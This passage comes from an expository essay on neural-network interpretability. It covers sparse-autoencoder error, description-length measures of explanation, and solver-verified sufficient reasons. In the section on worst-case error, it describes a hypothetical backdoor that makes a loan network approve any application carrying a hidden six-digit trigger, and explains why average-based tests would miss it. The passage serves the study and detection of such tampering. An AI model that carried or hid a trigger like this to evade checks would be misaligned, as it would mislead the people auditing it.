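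A ceiling below perfect accuracy is legitimate if the rule can use only part of the input, such as income and debts, or if it predicts a language model's sampled text instead of its probabilities. When the model gives a token a probability of 0.7, even a perfect account of the model will predict the sampled token correctly only 70% of the time.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The residual that researchers have studied most closely comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network trained to reconstruct another network's activations. It has a dictionary of directions, called latents, and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. There are often many times more latents than there are numbers in the activation. Many latents seem to correspond to something a person can name, such as French text. The reconstruction is never exact, and researchers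 call the difference between the activation and its reconstruction the SAE's error, or "dark matter".

This residual comes from a description of activations, not outputs. Researchers can still measure its effect on outputs by replacing the original activation with the reconstruction and running the rest of the network.

The error is substantial, though its size depends on the measure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations of a middle layer. In a related method that traces how latents influence each other in an 18-layer model, 39% of the weighted influence passed through error terms. The survey warns that such percentages are not comparable. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, it gives the fitted curve

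unexplained fraction = 0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317),

where d is the number of latents. According to this formula, about 31% of the variance is unexplained with 16,000 latents and about 22% with a million. No number of latents would bring it below 18.6%, although that floor is an extrapolation beyond the dictionaries that anyone has measured.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* whether this error has any structure. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of several open models, used 150,000 of them to fit linear formulas that predict the error from the activation, and tested the formulas on the rest. The formulas explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the size of the error. They explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error itself, which includes both size and direction, and Engels and colleagues describe about half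 as typical.

The error is the activation minus the SAE's output, and the SAE is deterministic, so some formula of the activation must predict the error perfectly. Engels and colleagues were surprised that a linear formula does so well, because SAEs build activations out of linear pieces and might have been expected to capture most of what is linearly predictable. The linear formulas do more than correct the known tendency of SAEs to make their reconstructions too small, because the predicted error would then point in the same direction as the activation, and it mostly doesn't.

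Tokens that a small SAE reconstructs badly are mostly ones that a larger SAE also reconstructs badly. In the middle layers, enlarging the dictionary while keeping the number of active latents fixed left the part of the error that the linear formulas could not predict about the same size.

This unpredictable part looks more like noise than the rest. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the two parts separately, the SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. But the difference is small, and SAE outputs from earlier components of the network could predict 4% to 14% of the supposedly unpredictable part. Both parts damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

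Later work suggests that some of the remainder reflects the choice of dictionary. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs specialised in clinical text. The specialised SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable, which suggests that the general-purpose ones missed structure they could have represented. The remainder may also not behave like noise when the inputs change. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), inputs unlike the training data often produced larger reconstruction errors. Some latents that SAEs do capture had also looked like artefacts because they are active on a large share of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun (2025) argues that these latents have functions in the model and that researchers should not dismiss them as training noise.

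Whether SAE error does more harm than random error depends on how the random error is chosen. In GPT-2 small, Wes Gurnee replaced activations with either their SAE reconstructions or random points equally far from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, which suggested that SAEs systematically lose something important.

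Lee and Heimersheim (2024) confirmed this result in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* but questioned the comparison. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim generated artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones and used the difference between two of them as the random error. These errors changed the outputs about as much as SAE errors of the same size, although the comparison varied considerably from layer to layer.

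SAE error is therefore probably no more harmful than realistic random error of equal size. This doesn't show that SAE error is noise, because patterned error can be as harmful as random error. Engels and colleagues could predict much of the SAE error, so at least part of it is patterned.

One also can't tell how important a component is from its share of the variance. The survey describes an SAE in which 593 latents covered the neighbourhood of a single high-variance direction. Replacing the values along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. The survey also describes an experiment that split a model's representation of a concept into a small component, with 6% to 7% of the variance, and a large remainder. Swapping the small component for that of a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers in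 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the large remainder was swapped. The experiment used proprietary models and the survey found no replication, but it illustrates how an explanation could cover over 90% of the variance and miss most of what drives the behaviour.

### Average error and worst-case error

Most of the figures above are averages over many inputs, and an average can hide complete failures. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary study of Gemma 2 2B, examined how the model chooses a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The researchers selected a circuit of about 1,000 latents and error terms, a subset of the model's components that supposedly makes this choice. They then set every component outside the circuit to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived.

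The average score was 0.833, where 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. Prompts on which the model had almost no preference inflated this average, because dividing by a number close to zero gave extreme scores. When the researchers kept only the 16,433 prompts (out of 50,538) on which the model was confident, the average fell to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the other half.

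Removing a group of error terms from the circuit also destroyed its performance, and restoring a few latents from later layers repaired it completely. The researchers suspect that the errors contain early versions of information that SAEs at later layers can represent, but they did not confirm this.

A hidden trigger is the extreme case. Suppose somebody has tampered with a loan network's training so that it approves any application whose reference number ends in one particular string of six digits. Reference numbers are otherwise arbitrary, so the string turns up in one application in a million. Suppose also that an analyst has found a rule that matches the network perfectly on every other application. The rule's fidelity is then above 99.9999%. In the notation used earlier, where e(x) is the difference between network and rule, the average error

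E[|e(x)|]

is less than one in a million, while the worst-case error

max |e(x)|

is 1, as large as it can be.

The four tests would probably miss this residual. A random sample of 1,000 applications has about a 0.1% chance of containing the trigger, and the analyst would need about 3 million applications for a 95% chance. Epiplexity has the same problem because it also averages over the input distribution. The best program may leave out the trigger unless the dataset is very large.

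How much this matters depends on who chooses the inputs. At 100,000 applications a year, honest applicants would hit the trigger about once a decade, and the bank could safely ignore it when estimating next year's approvals. But a fraudster who knew the digits would hit it every time. The rule's average error therefore describes its reliability only when the people choosing the inputs don't know where it fails.

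The analyst can improve the odds by testing what the rule implies instead of sampling at random. The rule implies that reference numbers make no difference, so the analyst could take one application that the network refuses and try all million six-digit endings. This would expose a six-digit trigger, but no feasible number of runs would be enough to find a 40-digit one. Someone who examined the weights might still find it, and a proof that limited the rule's error on every possible input would have to account for it.

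## When is a description short enough to be an explanation?

An analyst can always shrink the residual by lengthening the rule. With a separate clause for each of the 50 applicants it gets wrong, the loan rule would match all 1,000 decisions, but those clauses wouldn't help predict the decision for a new applicant. A fair measure of a rule therefore has to count its length as well as its errors. The minimum description length (MDL) principle does this by expressing both in bits.

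### The loan decisions in bits

Suppose the analyst and a colleague both have the 1,000 applications, and the analyst wants to send the colleague the network's decisions in as few bits as possible. The message can consist of a hypothesis H, which here is a rule, followed by whatever the colleague needs to correct the rule's mistakes. Its total length is

L(H) + L(D | H),

where D stands for the decisions, L(H) is the length of the rule, and L(D | H) is the length of the decisions for someone who already has the rule. Such a message is a two-part code, and the MDL principle is to prefer the hypothesis with the smallest total.

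In the best possible code, an outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. (A code that handles many decisions together can get close to fractional lengths.) Without a rule, the colleague knows only that the network approves half of the applicants, so each decision takes 1 bit and the message takes 1,000 bits. With the rule, the colleague expects each decision to follow it with probability 0.95. A decision that follows the rule takes log₂(1/0.95) = 0.074 bits, and one that doesn't takes log₂(1/0.05) = 4.32 bits. The corrections therefore take 950 × 0.074 + 50 × 4.32 = 286 bits. If the rule takes 60 bits, the total is 346 bits.

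The analyst could then add a clause about the self-employed. The network approves 70 of the 100 self-employed applicants whose incomes exceed their debts, so the clause can't refuse them all. Suppose the 30 the network refuses are exactly those who have been in business for less than two years, and the analyst can express this in 40 bits. The longer rule is wrong in 20 cases, so its corrections take 141 bits.

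| Description | Rule (bits) | Corrections (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approve if income exceeds debts | 60 | 286 | 346 |
| The same, except for new businesses | 100 | 141 | 241 |
| The same, with the last 20 exceptions listed | 238 | 0 | 238 |

Listing the last 20 exceptions takes about 138 bits, because the analyst has to specify which 20 of the 1,000 applicants they are. The list replaces 141 bits of corrections, so memorising the exceptions saves only about 3 bits over treating them as noise. The clause about new businesses saves 145 bits and takes 40 to state.

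The lengths of 60 and 40 bits are assumptions. The rule "approve if income exceeds debts" would take 60 bits in a language of 4,096 equally common words, since it has five words and each would take 12 bits. But the ranking of the first three descriptions doesn't depend on the exact lengths. The rule is worth including if it is shorter than 714 bits, and the clause if it is shorter than 145.

Counting bits also guards against coincidental patterns. Suppose the analyst checks the last 20 exceptions against 1,000 irrelevant attributes. An attribute that splits them 15 to 5 would shorten the corrections by about 4 bits, but specifying one attribute out of 1,000 takes 10 bits, so the analyst should leave it out. An attribute that splits them 19 to 1 would save over 14 bits and be worth including, but a split at least that uneven would turn up by chance in only about 4% of such searches.

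A clause can save bits even if it changes no predictions. If the clause said only that the network refuses 30% of the self-employed applicants in question, the colleague would be less surprised by the refusals, and the corrections would take about 227 bits instead of 286.

### Kolmogorov's structure function

In the early 1970s, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a general way to divide data into structure and noise. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A model of x is a finite set S of strings that includes x, and it takes at most about log₂|S| bits to pick x out of the set. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) gives the structure function of x as

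h(α) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ α }.

Here α is a budget for describing the model, and h(α) is the smallest amount of noise that remains within that budget.

For the loan network, x is the list of 1,000 decisions, and a suitable S contains every list that differs from a given rule's decisions in a given number of places. With almost no budget, S has to contain every possible list, and the noise is 1,000 bits. The first 60 bits of the budget describe the rule about income and debts and reduce the noise to about 282 bits, a reduction of 12 bits for each bit used. The next 40 bits describe the clause about new businesses, and each reduces the noise by 3.6 bits. After that, the analyst can only list exceptions, and each additional bit reduces the noise by one bit.

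Kolmogorov called a string "probabilistically random" if, starting from a fairly small budget, its function falls by one bit for each bit added to the budget. The total length is then about the same however many exceptions the analyst lists, so it can't determine by itself where the model should end. The theory therefore chooses the simplest model that achieves the shortest total, known as the algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic. In the loan example this is the 100-bit rule, so those 100 bits count as structure and the other 138 as noise.

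A good model should also make the data typical, meaning that someone who has the model can't describe the data in far fewer than log₂|S| bits. The 60-bit rule fails this test because it implies that the decisions need another 282 bits, while the clause and the list of 20 exceptions describe them in 178. The 104-bit difference measures the pattern that the rule leaves out.

Nobody can be sure of having found the shortest description. An analyst can run more programs for longer and keep the shortest one that prints the decisions, and *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* explains that one can approach the shortest two-part code this way. But a shorter program may still be running, and no general method can tell whether it will ever stop. The paper also says that one can't even approach the size of the gap in the typicality test step by step, but that this matters little to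 someone who wants the best model rather than a score for it.

The impossibility also has a short proof. Suppose some procedure could correctly certify that a string has no description shorter than a million bits. A program of a few thousand bits could apply the procedure to one string after another and print the first one it certified. That program would then describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The 20 exceptions might therefore follow from some formula that nobody has tried.

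The definition also allows too many models. One is the set of all decision lists that some 100-bit rule with 20 exceptions could produce. The set has at most 2²³⁸ members, so picking out the bank's list takes at most 238 bits. If both parties already know the language of the rules, defining the set takes only a few more bits. The total is about as short as before, but this model is much simpler than the rule. It would replace the rule as the minimal sufficient statistic, and the rule would count as noise.

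According to *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024), this problem affects every string that contains little information about which programs eventually halt, because the structure function is flat for all such strings. The paper takes these to include all strings in the physical world, and concludes that two-part codes need restrictions like those MDL imposes. For the loan network, the analyst might decide in advance that a model must be a single rule in a particular language, with a stated number of exceptions.

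Restricting the language makes a complete search possible in principle. A computer that tested a billion rules a second could try every 60-bit rule in about 37 years, but it would need about 40 trillion years to try every 100-bit rule.

### Why the weights eventually become cheaper

The rule takes 60 bits however many applications the message covers, but each application adds an average of 0.286 bits of corrections. The network's weights also have a fixed length, so with enough applications, sending the weights takes fewer bits than sending the rule and its corrections.

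The calculation that follows is not taken from the literature. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a small language model with 67 million weights. Suppose the loan network has as many, and stores each in 16 bits. The weights then take 67,000,000 × 16 = 1.07 billion bits, and the two messages are equally long when the number of applications is

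n = 1.07 billion / 0.286 ≈ 3.7 billion.

Beyond that number of applications, the shortest message contains the network and no rule. The bank, at 100,000 applications a year, would take 37,000 years to reach it, but a language model would reach it much sooner because it makes a prediction for every token. A more accurate rule only raises the number, to about 7.6 billion applications if the error rate is 2%.

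The mathematics is correct. Statisticians use MDL to infer a model from limited data, and the amount of data determines how much detail they can justify. An analyst who can query the network forever can eventually justify every weight. Going by total length alone, that analyst would eventually choose the network over any rule with a fixed error rate, however small. But the income rule can't stop explaining the network's decisions just because the bank has had more customers.

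### Outputs, activations, weights or steps

The loan message describes only the network's outputs. Researchers who want to know how a network works have tried to compress what happens inside it.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply MDL to activations. They treat a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a code for sending a network's activations to a friend. The friend receives the dictionary of latents once, and then, for each token, a list of the active latents and their strengths. If L₀ of the D latents are active and each strength takes B bits, a token costs at most about

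L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

bits. In one SAE for GPT-2, 65 of 25,000 latents are active at a time. With strengths of 7 bits, a token costs 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 bits for sending the 768 original activations at the same precision.

The other extreme is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one latent is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this code needs 13,993 bits per token, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets. Their formula adds them, which gives about 7 + 1,999 = 2,006. The SAE still needs the fewest bits of the three, but the comparison favours it because its reconstructions leave 7% of the variance unexplained, while the other two codes are lossless.

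These description lengths per token leave out the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the dictionary's length is fixed, so with enough data the lists of latents make up most of the total. The loan network's weights also have a fixed length, so their share of the total shrinks as the data grows. A dictionary with an entry for every sequence would be far too large for any computer to store, but its size affects the number of bits per token only through log₂ D.

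Minimising description length sometimes gives better dictionaries than maximising sparsity. Suppose that 10% of tokens are in French, 10% are about food, and the two properties are independent. An SAE could have one latent for each property, or three latents for "French only", "food only" and "both". The three latents are sparser, with an average of 0.19 active per token instead of 0.20. But encoding each latent separately takes about 0.954 bits per token with three latents, compared with 0.938 with two. The extra latent would shorten the description only if French and food occurred together often enough.

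Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs of different sizes on handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The least sparse SAEs used small fragments of digits, while the sparsest used something close to whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description used pen strokes that several digits share, which is roughly how a person might describe the digits.

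Besides shortness, they require "independent additivity", which means that someone can understand a group of latents by understanding each one separately. Without it, the reader of a 25,000-latent dictionary might have to consider over 300 million pairs of latents.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, compress the weights instead. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, divides a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. For each input, the method estimates which components affect the output most, and it trains those few to reproduce the output without the others. It also favours components of low rank. (A matrix of rank 1 detects a single pattern in its input and responds with a single pattern in its output.) In an idealised version, the cost of an input is the sum, over the active components, of

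log₂ C + α × rank,

where C is the number of components and α is the number of bits for each number the code has to specify.

Naming one of 1,024 components takes 10 bits. Two components of rank 1 that always act together take 20 + 2α bits to describe separately and 10 + 2α if the researcher merges them, where α is the number of bits added per unit of rank. If α is 0, merging everything gives the shortest description, and the only component is the original network. If α is very large, every component has rank 1. The researcher therefore decides how finely to divide the network by setting α.

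Braun and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of toy network whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered the mechanisms with small errors. It worked less well on a network they built by hand to compute four functions. Small changes in the training settings led to very different results. They picked the decomposition they show from many runs, and it is only roughly right.

A description of this kind can be very short and still explain nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate component for every input, each designed to produce the right output for that input alone, and one further component that makes the total match the original weights. Only one component is active at a time, so the description for each input is short, but the decomposition as a whole is just a table of answers. To exclude such cases, they require that removing any combination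 of inactive components leaves the output unchanged.

They also doubt that weights are the right thing to compress. They ultimately want a short description of the computation, the steps by which the network turns an input into an output. How briefly the weights involved can be described is only a proxy for how briefly the computation can be, and they know of no general way to measure how simple a component's computation is.

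*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* questions whether researchers should worry about description length at this stage. Bushnaq says he understands GPT-4 about as well as a 17th-century scholar would understand a Toyota Corolla. The scholar would need to know how combustion engines work. He would not need a blueprint of every plate and cable, or a view on how to trade the blueprint's length against its accuracy. Bushnaq would like to be able to write, without any training process, a sketch of a program that can talk.

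One reply to Bushnaq was that we should start from the complete trace of the program as it runs on all the training data, rather than from the length of the blueprint, and that understanding comes from compressing that trace. This would remove the difficulty with the 3.7 billion applications. A network with 67 million weights does about 67 million multiplications for each application, and sending the weights doesn't reduce that number. The rule needs only one comparison and an average of 0.286 bits of corrections per application, so its trace is shorter however many applications there are. But someone would still have to show that the network's multiplications amount to comparing income with debts, which might take a proof.

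Others in the discussion doubted that a short, illuminating account exists. One thought that language models may have no "key internal gears". Another guessed that even a tiny story-writing model would become tens to hundreds of megabytes of spaghetti code if converted into an ordinary program. One of the models they discussed has 21 million weights, which take up 42 megabytes at 16 bits each, so the code might well take up more space than the weights.

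Bushnaq and the first reply seem to want different kinds of understanding. The principle of combustion explains how cars can move at all, while a trace explains why a particular car moved as it did. The loan rule is a claim about one network, so someone who understood how networks in general learn to judge loans would still have to examine this one to find out how it treats new businesses.

### Simplicity within a limit on error

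Gauderis and colleagues set a minimum level of faithfulness and then look for the simplest explanation that reaches it, which avoids the crossover without measuring traces. If the bank tolerates errors in 5% of cases, the 60-bit rule and the billion-bit network both qualify, and the rule is shorter however many applications there are. If it tolerates 2%, the 100-bit rule is the shortest description that qualifies. If it tolerates none, the analyst has to list every exception, and beyond about 7.6 billion applications the weights are again shorter than the rule and its list. Which rule counts as the explanation therefore depends on the error limit the user chooses.

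They also divide complexity into two kinds. Representation complexity is the amount of description needed for a model's parts and how they fit together. An engineer could describe the loan network as a vast number of simple on-off switches, but the wiring diagram would be enormous. Describing it as one block would remove the wiring, but the engineer would then have to describe everything inside the block. "Subtract debts from income, then check whether the result is above zero" is much shorter than either description because it has two simple parts and almost no wiring.

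Interpretation complexity is the amount of information needed to relate the parts to concepts that people have. Suppose a different decomposition saves 10 bits by replacing income and debts with two mixtures of income, debts and age that have no name in banking. If explaining the mixtures to a loan officer takes an extra 50 bits, the full explanation is 40 bits longer. Gauderis and colleagues call this the parsimony criterion: compressing a representation helps only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to the interpretation.

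A computer can measure how long a description is, but how hard it is to interpret depends on the person. Gauderis and colleagues propose choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of representation they expect people to find easier, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If shorter descriptions in this code are never harder to interpret, every compression improves the explanation. The reasoning is sound, but a sceptic would question the premise, and experiments are needed to test whether people do find those representations easier.

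### Does short mean understandable?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. In Kolmogorov's theory, changing the programming language alters the complexity of any string by at most a constant, because one can always add a program that translates between the two languages. A translator of a few thousand bits makes no practical difference to a billion bits of data, but it is far longer than a 60-bit rule. If a language had a one-bit name for the bank's whole network, a single bit would describe every decision perfectly, but the definition of the language would have to contain the billion bits of weights.

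Less extreme choices of language also matter. Suppose the analyst's language has no term for being self-employed, and defining one takes 200 bits. The clause about new businesses then takes 240 bits instead of 40. On 1,000 applications it saves only 145 bits, so the shortest description omits it and treats the 30 refusals as noise. Including the clause makes the description shorter only after about 1,700 applications. Two analysts with different vocabularies could therefore disagree about what is structure and what is noise, even with the same data and no mistakes.

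It would help to choose the language before searching for a rule, and to use the language of the people who need the explanation. For a loan officer, it might consist of the terms on the application form, with simple arithmetic and comparisons. The officer would then at least know what every word of a short rule means.

A short rule can still be hard to use, because its length doesn't measure the work of applying it. "Encrypt the application number and approve if the result is even" is a short rule, but no loan officer could apply it by hand. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that standard complexity assumes unlimited computing power, which makes it a poor model of people, and they suggest epiplexity as an alternative.

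A long description can also be easy to understand and use. A table of the minimum income for each of 500 postcodes might take thousands of bits, but anyone could look up a postcode in it. Mathematicians often find a proof easier to follow when it includes intermediate steps they could have worked out for themselves.

The evidence that compression helps people understand networks is encouraging but informal. The pen strokes look sensible, and Bushnaq and colleagues found most pieces of their language model easy to interpret. But besides shortness, Ayonrinde and colleagues required latents that a person can understand separately, and Bushnaq and colleagues required components that someone can safely remove. Ayonrinde and colleagues hope that description length could reduce the need for slow and expensive ratings by people. Researchers would first have to check that the two agree, for example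 by giving groups of people rules of equal fidelity but different lengths and measuring how well each group predicts the network's next decisions.

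## When do a rule's conditions guarantee the output?

Every rule so far has had exceptions, and it was hard to decide how many to allow and how to count them. A stricter approach is to look for conditions that have no exceptions, even if they cover only some of the inputs. "Income exceeds debts" is not such a condition, because the network refused 30 self-employed applicants who met it.

Research on this approach usually starts from a single decision. A sufficient reason for the decision is a set of input features that forces the output: as long as those features keep their values, the output stays the same whatever values the others take. In symbols, a set S of features forces the output for an input x if

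f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that agrees with x on S.

The set must also be minimal, meaning that it loses this guarantee if anyone removes a feature from it. Without this requirement the whole application form would count as a reason. Other names for a sufficient reason are "abductive explanation" and, when all the features are yes-or-no, "prime implicant". (This is a different idea from statistical sufficiency, the strict standard for noise.)

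### A network with three inputs

Suppose a small loan network takes only three yes-or-no inputs: whether income exceeds debts, whether the applicant has worked for at least two years, and whether someone has guaranteed the loan. There are eight possible combinations of inputs. The network approves the loan if income exceeds debts and at least one of the other two inputs is yes.

| Income exceeds debts | Two years' work | Guarantor | Decision | Sufficient reasons |
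|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | income and work; income and guarantor |
| yes | yes | no | approve | income and work |
| yes | no | yes | approve | income and guarantor |
| yes | no | no | refuse | work and guarantor |
| no | yes | yes | refuse | income |
| no | yes | no | refuse | income |
| no | no | yes | refuse | income |
| no | no | no | refuse | income; work and guarantor |

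The applicant in the top row has two sufficient reasons for approval. If income and work stay at "yes", the network approves with or without a guarantor, but neither "yes" alone guarantees approval. The same is true of income and the guarantor, whatever the value for work. An applicant who hears only one of these reasons gets a correct but incomplete explanation.

The applicant in the bottom row also has two, of different sizes. A minimal set is therefore not always the smallest one.

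In Salmon's example, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Being a man is enough by itself to guarantee that outcome, so minimality excludes the pills from any sufficient reason.

### How a solver finds a reason

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) describes the standard procedure, which starts with every feature fixed and goes through them one at a time. For each feature, a solver looks for a combination of values for that feature and those already freed that would change the output. The feature stays fixed if the solver finds one and is permanently freed otherwise.

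The order in which the procedure tries to free the inputs determines which reason the analyst gets. For the applicant with three noes, if the procedure starts with income, it frees income, because the network refuses whatever the income when work and guarantor are both fixed at "no". It keeps work fixed, because freeing it as well would allow an approval (income yes, work yes), and it keeps the guarantor fixed for the same reason. The result is "work and guarantor". If the procedure starts with work instead, it frees work, then the guarantor, and the result is "income".

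With numerical features, a solver can't try every combination. It can carry ranges through the network instead. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that gives the input (0, 1, 1) a score of 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. To test whether the second and third features force the answer, they hold both at 1 and let the first vary between 0 and 1. One hidden neuron adds twice the first feature, twice the second and the third, so its value lies between 3 and 5. After the same arithmetic for the other neurons, the score for class 1 lies between 15 and 22, and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. Class 2 therefore wins for every value of the first feature. (The third feature turns out to be enough alone.)

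If the two ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the ranges may be wider than the range of scores that can occur. The solver then splits the problem into two cases, one with some neuron on and one with it off, and computes narrower ranges for each. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every neuron.

An image has hundreds of features, so explaining it takes hundreds of these queries. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) saves time by trying to free half of the features at once and splitting the group only if that fails. For neural additive models, which add up the outputs of one small network per feature, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the number of queries to roughly the logarithm of the number of features.

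### Settling for a high probability

A cheaper alternative is to accept a set of features that nearly always preserves the output. With a tolerance δ, the condition becomes

P(f(x′) = f(x) | x′ agrees with x on S) ≥ 1 − δ,

where x′ comes from some stated distribution. Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, two years after LIME, looks for sets of this kind by sampling.

A set of conditions that makes the output highly probable can be much smaller than one that guarantees it. Suppose a network approves anyone who passes at least 11 of 21 yes-or-no tests, and an applicant passes all of them. Guaranteeing approval requires fixing 11 of those results. If the other results are like fair coin tosses, fixing 7 gives a 97% probability of approval. With 1,001 tests and a pass mark of 501, fixing about 50 gives a 95% probability, while a guarantee requires fixing 501.

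A reason that only has to hold with high probability may omit the features that matter. In the three-input network, suppose 90% of applicants have two years' work, half have a guarantor, and the two are independent. An applicant whose income exceeds their debts then has a 95% chance of approval, so at δ = 0.05 income is a reason by itself. The bank could give this reason to an applicant who has a guarantor but has only just started work. Yet the network approves only half of the applicants with enough income and less than two years' work. Fixing one more feature has lowered the probability from 95% to 50%, which can't happen with a strict reason. Because the probability can fall in this way, dropping features one by one may miss a shorter set that passes.

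Bassan and colleagues used a solver to check how often the pixel sets from Anchors were strictly sufficient. Across 100 images from each dataset, they were sufficient for 25% of handwritten digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of small colour photographs. Anchors was not designed to guarantee strict sufficiency, so these figures do not show that it fails by its own standard. But a user who reads "because of these pixels" as a guarantee would usually be wrong. Anchors took about a second or less per image, whereas the solver-based method took 2 minutes for a digit and almost 3 hours for a traffic sign.

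### The cost of certainty

In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025), Wurm studies how hard it is to check a rule that covers many inputs, of the form "if the input meets this condition, the output meets that one". Wurm proves that deciding whether such a rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.) In a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof, which here is essentially an input that breaks the rule. Co-NP-complete problems are the hardest of this kind. Nobody knows a method that solves them quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

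In the proof, Wurm converts a logical formula into a network whose output reaches 1 only if some choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when no such choice exists, and deciding that is known to be co-NP-complete. The result covers thresholds on single features, conditions on weighted sums such as income minus debts, and conditions such as "at least 11 of these 21". Deciding whether a set of rules is free of contradictions, or whether it settles the output for every input, is at least as hard.

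These statements apply to the worst case, and some networks are much easier to check. For example, it is easy to verify the rule "approve if income exceeds debts" for a network that only subtracts debts from income. Experiments are needed to find out how well solvers handle trained networks.

### Results from current solvers

*VeriX* (2022), an earlier solver-based method, mentions a predecessor that could handle one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) scales to networks with 230,000 ReLU units. Its procedure is faster largely because it starts each search for a counterexample from the near miss found by the previous search. The table gives the paper's averages for images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each. "Allowed change" is how much each free pixel's value may change, where 1 is the difference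 between black and white.

| ReLU units | Allowed change | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| 24,600 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The last row is an average over only three images, and the two larger networks were specially trained to resist small changes to the input.

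An explanation that guarantees the output may still contain many unnecessary pixels, because a solver that runs out of time on a pixel has to keep it fixed to be safe. When De Palma and colleagues applied the usual definition to their largest network, the explanations averaged 452 pixels, and the solver had not found a counterexample for any of them. The guarantee was valid, but nobody had shown that the sets were close to minimal. They therefore divide the explanation into pixels with a known counterexample and pixels that remain undecided, and let the undecided ones vary in later queries. With this change, the explanation contained 457 of the 784 pixels in the image, the solver found counterexamples for 207 of them, and the process took a third of the time. With the usual definition, a colour photograph took over seven hours.

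Bassan and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network gives a range for each output that always includes the original's value, so a set that forces the answer in the small network also forces it in the original. If the solver can't decide, they undo some of the merging. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, merging reduced the average explanation from 409 pixels to 204.

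Even so, Bassan and colleagues and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* both say that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

### From single decisions to a rule

A sufficient reason guarantees the output for every input that shares the fixed values, but with numerical features this may be a tiny part of the input space. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, look for whole regions instead. Their toy network has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden neurons, which compute

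a = max(0, 2x₁ + x₃) and b = max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

The network outputs class 1 if a is at least 4b. For the input (1, 1, 3), a is 5 and b is 0, so the output is class 1.

Any two of the three features form a sufficient reason for this answer, but each pair covers only a line through the cube of possible inputs. Kolárik and colleagues can instead require hidden neurons to stay on or off, as they are for the chosen input. The second neuron stays off when x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃, which guarantees class 1 for five-sixths of the cube. This condition relates the features to each other, which a list of fixed values cannot do. It still misses some class 1 inputs, because a little algebra shows that the network answers class 1 exactly when 4x₂ ≤ 6x₁ + 5x₃.

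For larger networks, the solver assumes that the chosen input produces a different class from the one the network actually gives, which is a contradiction. The proof of this contradiction may use only some of the facts about the input, and these become the rule's condition. This method, from *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025), needs one query instead of one per feature. By fixing the states of neurons or giving the solver hints about their likely states, Kolárik and colleagues explained decisions of networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons, within time limits of 5 to 15 minutes. On a heart-attack dataset, the earlier version never finished with more than four layers.

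The resulting conditions can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes. The weights of even the largest network in these tests would fit in about 5 megabytes, so a condition covering one region can be far longer than a description of the entire network. Kolárik and colleagues reply that software can turn such a formula into a picture within seconds. The picture may help someone see what the region contains, but nobody could state the formula or apply it by hand.

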